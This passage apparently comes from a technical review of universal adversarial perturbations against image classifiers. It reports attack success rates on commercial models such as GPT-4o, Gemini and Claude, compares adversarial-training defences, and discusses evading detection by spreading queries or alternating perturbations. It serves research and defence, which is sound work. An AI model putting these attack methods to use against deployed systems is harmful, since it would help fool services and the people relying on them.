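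| Rounds of adaptation | GPT-4o, from zero | GPT-4o, learned start | Gemini 2.0, from zero | Gemini 2.0, learned start | Claude, from zero | Claude, learned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25.0% | 54.7% | 22.0% | 49.0% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| 100 | 42.3% | 56.3% | 39.0% | 53.3% | 9.3% | 12.5% |
| 200 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 44.0% | 56.7% | 9.7% | 11.7% |
| 300 | 52.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

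The last rate for Claude in the main comparison is 15.9%. On GPT-4o, 50 rounds from the learned start did slightly better than 300 from zero. The gap between the two starts shrank from 29.7 points after 50 rounds to 9.7 after 300, and the attack from zero was still improving. It might have caught up with more rounds, so this is stronger evidence that a learned start saves rounds than that it leads to a better final perturbation.

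The comparison may also include fewer tests than one would expect from 100 targets. Nearly all its rates are multiples of a third of a percentage point, as they would be with 300 tests, or 30 pictures for each of ten targets. With only ten targets, a gap of 30 points would still be convincing, but differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The rounds in the table also exclude the computation used to learn v, which means adapting it repeatedly to many targets. An attacker with one target might do better to use that computation for more rounds starting from zero, while an attacker who wants perturbations for hundreds of targets can spread it across all of them.

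The algorithm also draws the targets for learning v from the same pool as the targets it later attacks, so some of the advantage may come from extra optimisation on those targets. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Lu and colleagues report that the learned start also works well for targets that were not used to learn it. Another useful control would be to start from the finished perturbation for a different target, which requires no meta-learning. If that saved as many rounds, Reptile would be unnecessary.

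## Tests of defences and estimates of black-box risk

One defence against universal perturbations is to train the network on them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, added one of them to each of about half the training pictures, and trained the network for five more passes over the data. A new universal perturbation, computed for the retrained network, fooled it on 76.2% of pictures, compared with 93.7% before. Repeating the procedure with ten new perturbations raised the fooling rate to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%. The retrained network also made slightly more mistakes on clean pictures.

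A network can learn to ignore ten fixed universal perturbations without becoming robust in general. The network has many universal perturbations that are nearly perpendicular to each other, so an attacker can compute another one. Later defences therefore update the perturbations while the network trains. This requires a lot of computation because a strong universal perturbation takes many gradient steps and the network changes after every batch.

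### Training against shared perturbations

*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* starts from a comparison of three average losses:

clean loss ≤ loss under the worst single perturbation ≤ loss when each picture gets its own worst perturbation

In the earlier example with three pictures, separate perturbations fool all three, but no single one fools more than two. Ordinary adversarial training lowers the loss from perturbations chosen separately for each image. This also protects against universal perturbations, but it trains the network to resist attacks that no single perturbation could carry out, which considerably reduces its accuracy on clean images.

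Shared adversarial training splits each batch into groups and computes one perturbation per group with a few PGD steps. With one image per group, it is ordinary adversarial training, and larger groups bring it closer to training against a universal perturbation. It takes no longer than ordinary adversarial training. One pass over CIFAR-10 takes 189 seconds, compared with 3,118 seconds for Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' procedure.

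The researchers measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ budget, on the 0 to 255 scale, at which a universal perturbation caused 75% errors. On CIFAR-10, groups of 64 raised this budget from 14.9 to 22.7 without loss of clean accuracy, and to 44.1 when accuracy fell from 93.25% to 90%. At equal accuracy, ordinary adversarial training came within about 5 of these values. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the budget rose from 8.4 to 25.6 while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%. A better attack might need a smaller budget.

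The method gives less protection against image-specific attacks. The researchers compared the budgets needed to impose a false scene on a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. After shared training, a universal perturbation needed a budget of 111.7, while an image-specific one needed only 5.9. After ordinary adversarial training, the budgets were 62.5 and 11. They argue that an image-specific perturbation can erase edges in the picture, while a universal one, made without seeing the picture, can only add new patterns. Shared training mainly teaches the network to resist added patterns.

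### One perturbation that changes with the network

Shafahi and colleagues avoid the inner PGD steps by keeping a single perturbation v throughout training. For each batch, they add v to the images, update the weights to lower the loss, and then move v by one sign step to raise it. The next batch starts from the updated v, so the attack accumulates over thousands of batches. This takes twice as much computation as ordinary training and about a quarter as much as seven-step PGD training. A variant that gets both gradients from the same backward pass takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

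Their results on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, cheaper version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, where AlexNet dropped from 56.4% to 49.5% while its accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% to 42.0%. The version that needed less computation reached only 28.3% under attack.

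A single v may not damage every class equally. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, found that a universal perturbation lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class except "bird". They therefore kept one perturbation per class during training. Their results for wide ResNets, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under attack second, were:

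| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% / 20.2% | 81.9% / 5.4% | 97.6% / 49.6% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 86.8% / 86.1% | 60.5% / 59.8% | not reported |
| Universal | 94.4% / 89.8% | 76.0% / 71.8% | 89.0% / 81.3% |
| Universal, one per class | 94.9% / 94.8% | 77.1% / 74.0% | 91.0% / 90.4% |

Benz and colleagues call the CIFAR-10 network "almost immune" because the attack lowers its accuracy by only 0.1 points. But they describe only one way of computing the attack, and networks trained against a slowly changing perturbation can look much stronger under one attack than under another.

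### A changing set of learned starts

*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* demonstrated this problem on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset, with patches that covered about 14% of each picture. After universal adversarial training, a network still classified 41% of pictures correctly when the attacker optimised the patch from random noise, but only 9% when the attacker started from part of a real photograph.

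The defence proposed there, meta adversarial training (MAT), keeps 1,000 starting perturbations instead of one. Each has its own target label and step size, both chosen in advance, which discourages them from all exploiting the same weakness. For each training picture, the method:

1. draws five of the stored perturbations and keeps the one that gives the highest loss;
2. improves it with five gradient steps towards its target label;
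3. trains the network on the picture with the improved perturbation;
4. moves the stored perturbation a quarter of the way towards the improved one.

The last step is Reptile, the meta-learning rule that Lu and colleagues later used to attack commercial models. Universal adversarial training resembles the special case that stores one perturbation, takes one gradient step and replaces the stored perturbation with the improved version.

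The researchers attacked each network within an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255, using up to 2,500 steps, several kinds of starting point and many step sizes. They reported the lowest accuracy.

| Training | Clean, ℓ∞ training | Worst ℓ∞ attack | Clean, patch training | Worst patch attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 55% | 2% |
| Image-specific adversarial | 48% | 21% | 57% | 6% |
| Universal adversarial | 46% | 17% | 49% | 9% |
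| MAT | 48% | 39% | 59% | 53% |

MAT lowered clean accuracy by seven points when it trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, but did not lower it when it trained against patches. The 17% for universal adversarial training is far below the 91.8% that Shafahi and colleagues reported. The budget here was 2.5 times as large and the task much harder, so the gap does not refute their result, but it is a good reason to test such defences with more than one attack.

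MAT took about two days on one graphics processor, an hour longer than image-specific adversarial training. Ordinary training took 11 hours.

### Can learned starts make adversarial training cheaper?

Yuan, Chen and Yu suggested that learned starting points like their meta perturbation could speed up adversarial training. Training with K gradient steps per picture takes K + 1 forward and backward passes, including the one that updates the weights, so replacing five steps with one would cut the passes from six to two. However, a network trained on one-step attacks may learn to resist only those attacks. In Shafahi and colleagues' test, the FGSM-trained network's accuracy fell to 51.0% under a universal perturbation, while the PGD-trained network kept 86.1%.

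Reducing the five steps to one lowered MAT's accuracy under the worst patch attack only from 53% to 45%. Image-specific training with five steps from random starts reached 6%, so a stored start can replace most of the steps when the threat is a universal patch. The meta-learning rule contributed little, since accuracy was still 50% when the improved patch simply replaced the stored one. Initialising the stored patches from real pictures mattered far more, because accuracy was 23% with random initial values.

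Later work on one-step training against image-specific attacks also reuses perturbations. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* starts FGSM from perturbations stored earlier in training. But de Jorge and colleagues trained robust networks with one gradient step from random noise, which doesn't have to be stored or learned. To be a useful starting point, a meta perturbation would have to outperform that method with the same amount of compute, and it would have to be updated as the network's weights change. The MAP experiment attacked networks that had already been trained, so it didn't test either requirement.

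### Defended models in the transfer benchmark

These defences faced attackers who could read the network. In their transfer benchmark, Wang and colleagues attacked five defended models with the same kind of image-specific perturbations, of up to 16/255, as the undefended ones, without adapting the attacks to the defences:

- The adversarially trained model comes from *Fast is better than free*, which trains with FGSM from random starts.
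- HGD and NRP each use a trained network to clean the picture before classification.
- Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common answer.
- DiffPure adds noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that turns noise into natural pictures. The noise should drown out the perturbation, and the generator should restore only what a natural picture would contain.

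The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer:

| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomised smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| I-FGSM with momentum | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| BSR | 44.8% | 84.7% | 33.2% | 76.3% | 32.4% |
| MEF | 47.6% | 86.7% | 41.2% | 81.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
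| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

Adversarial training does much worse than DiffPure against I-FGSM, but these rates also include the models' ordinary mistakes, and Wang and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean pictures. The results suggest that the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy is low. More than two dozen attacks of very different strength leave its error rate between 39% and 42%, which would be unlikely if the attacks caused most of those errors. The lowest rate for any attack is 38.4%.

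If the clean error rate is about 38% and attacks rarely correct a mistake, I-FGSM turns only about 3% of otherwise correct answers wrong, compared with about 37% for OPS and about 53% for DRA. DiffPure makes errors on fewer than 9% of pictures under some attacks, so its clean error rate must be much lower than 38%, and nearly all of its errors under OPS come from the attack. DiffPure protects well against weak transfer attacks but poorly against the strongest ones.

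One reason may be that averaging over an area cancels out noise but not a coherent pattern. Suppose the noise added to each colour value has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale, almost five times the perturbation budget of about 0.06. Averaging over 100 values reduces the noise to 0.03, but a perturbation that shifts all 100 in the same direction stays at 0.06. OPS optimises its perturbations under random changes to the picture, which may favour such patterns.

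Clean errors have little effect on targeted success rates, because a model with 1,000 labels rarely gives the attacker's chosen label by accident. Almost all the targeted attacks succeed less than 1% of the time against the adversarially trained model. But OPS produces the chosen label on 45.2% of pictures with that model and 39.1% with DiffPure, compared with only 19.7% with the undefended VGG-16. Nothing else in the benchmark shows this pattern, so the result needs replication. If it holds, these defences do not prevent even targeted transfer.

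### Asking the victim instead of using a surrogate

An attacker who can send many images to the victim model can use the scores or labels it returns instead of relying on transfer.

| | Query-based attack | Image-specific transfer | Transferred universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | Access to the victim's answers | A surrogate and the picture | A surrogate and, usually, similar pictures |
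| Queries while making the perturbation | Many | None | None |
| Work for each new picture | A new search | New gradients on the surrogate | One addition |
| What a defender might notice | Long runs of similar pictures | Little, if the attacker tries once | The same pattern in many pictures |
| Feedback during the search | After every query | None from the victim | None from the victim |

The number of queries depends heavily on the method. Estimating the gradient one value at a time takes 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 150,529 for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, so ten steps on the larger picture take about 1.5 million. Changing all the values at once in a random direction takes only one or two queries per direction but gives a much rougher estimate. An attacker who sees only labels can search along the line between the original picture and one that already gets a wrong label.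 Each query halves the uncertainty, so ten queries locate the decision boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attacker then has to move along the boundary and search again, many times.

In return, the attacker sees whether each change helps and can stop as soon as one works. A gradient-free search can also get past a defence that only hides its gradients. The MAT researchers checked for this with Patch-RS, which looks for a universal patch by making random changes. It cut the undefended network's accuracy to 4.8%, nearly as low as the best gradient attack did. The network trained with universal adversarial training kept 26.7% accuracy, compared with 9% under the best gradient attack, and the MAT network kept 56.9%, compared with 53%. Patch-RS was therefore weaker than the best gradient attack on both defended networks, and it gave no sign that MAT only hides its gradients.

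A transfer attacker can also make repeated attempts, but they tend to fail on the same pictures. In the earlier experiment with generators trained on VGG-16, one attempt fooled transformers 25.0% of the time. If attempts at that rate were independent, 40 in a row would all fail in only about one case in 100,000, but the measured success rate with 40 attempts was just 53.5%. More attempts from the same surrogate are therefore a poor substitute for feedback from the victim model.

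A service's chance of noticing a query-based attack depends on what it records. Thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account are easy to spot, but an attacker can spread them over time or across accounts. Attackers can also start from a transferred perturbation and use queries only to improve it.

### What a precomputed perturbation saves

Shafahi and colleagues built a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet in 482 seconds, or about half a millisecond per picture if it is applied to a million pictures. The MEF attack needs 200 gradients for every picture.

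An attacker using a universal perturbation also doesn't need to see the picture first. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* cites an attack that puts a translucent sticker on a camera lens, which adds roughly the same perturbation to everything the camera records. An image-specific attack would have to intercept each frame and compute a new perturbation in time. An attacker who builds a universal perturbation through queries can reuse it on all later pictures without making more queries.

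Reusing a perturbation makes the attack easier to detect, however. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that universal perturbations are hard to detect because they are so small, which is plausible for a single picture, but averaging many pictures can reveal them. If the colour value at one position varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60 on the 0 to 255 scale, the average over 400 photographs is uncertain by only about 3. A fixed change of 10 would therefore stand out against the average for clean photographs. An attacker can make detection harder by alternating between several perturbations, and a generator can produce new ones with little computation.

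### Estimating the risk from a few surrogates

A company that wants to know how exposed its model is to transfer attacks cannot test every surrogate an attacker might use. Cox and Bunzel propose testing a small set instead, including some that closely resemble the company's model and some that differ from it. They expect attacks from similar surrogates to transfer more often, and include dissimilar ones to cover perturbations the similar ones would miss.

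They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Both networks process the same pictures, and for each network a program tabulates how similar its activations are for every pair of pictures. After centring the two tables K and L, so that their rows and columns average zero, it computes their cosine similarity:

CKA = (sum of K_ij · L_ij) / √((sum of K_ij²) · (sum of L_ij²))

With a linear similarity measure and one activation per network, CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' activations. If three pictures give activations of 1, 0 and −1 in one network and 1, 1 and −2 in the other, the CKA is 0.75.

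Most pairs of convolutional networks have similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.57, with a median of about 0.45. Cox and Bunzel therefore suggest treating surrogates above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They recommend at least three surrogates, preferably five or more, with at least one from each group. The company would run attacks from all of them and fit a regression to estimate the risk.

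They do not specify the regression, but a simple version could predict attack success from CKA. If attacks succeeded 15% of the time from surrogates with a CKA of 0.35 and 40% of the time from surrogates with a CKA of 0.55, a straight line would predict 27.5% for a typical surrogate at 0.45. This estimate is useful for comparing two candidate models under the same attacks, but an attacker could succeed more often than it predicts.

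The choice of attack can matter more than the choice of surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, I-FGSM and OPS both attacked DiffPure using the same ResNet-50 surrogate, so the CKA between surrogate and victim was the same, but the error rate was 8.7% for I-FGSM and 88.9% for OPS. A company that tested only older attacks would have greatly underestimated the risk, and a stronger attack may appear after the test.

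Five surrogates is also a small sample. Suppose a company drew five at random from all those an attacker might use, and none produced a successful attack. At the usual 95% confidence level, up to 45% of the remaining surrogates could still produce one. To bring that figure below 5%, the company would have to test 59 surrogates without a successful attack. Cox and Bunzel choose their surrogates by similarity instead of at random. This may cover more kinds of attack, but it means even this calculation does not apply.

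An average over surrogates also understates the risk from an attacker who can try several, as in the deepfake study. Companies therefore need to report the attacker's best result over all surrogates and attacks alongside the average, and state how many attempts they allowed.

A guarantee would have to cover every perturbation within a budget, whatever surrogate produced it. Randomised smoothing can provide one, but only for perturbations up to a certain ℓ2 norm. Changing every colour value of a 224 by 224 image by 16/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 24 on the 0 to 1 scale, far more than such guarantees normally cover.

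Universal perturbations also make the average error rate a poor guide to the worst case. If there is a one in ten chance that an attacker has a perturbation that fools the model on 80% of pictures, the expected error rate from this attack is 8%. But the actual rate will be either zero or 80%, and an 80% rate will last until someone finds the perturbation.
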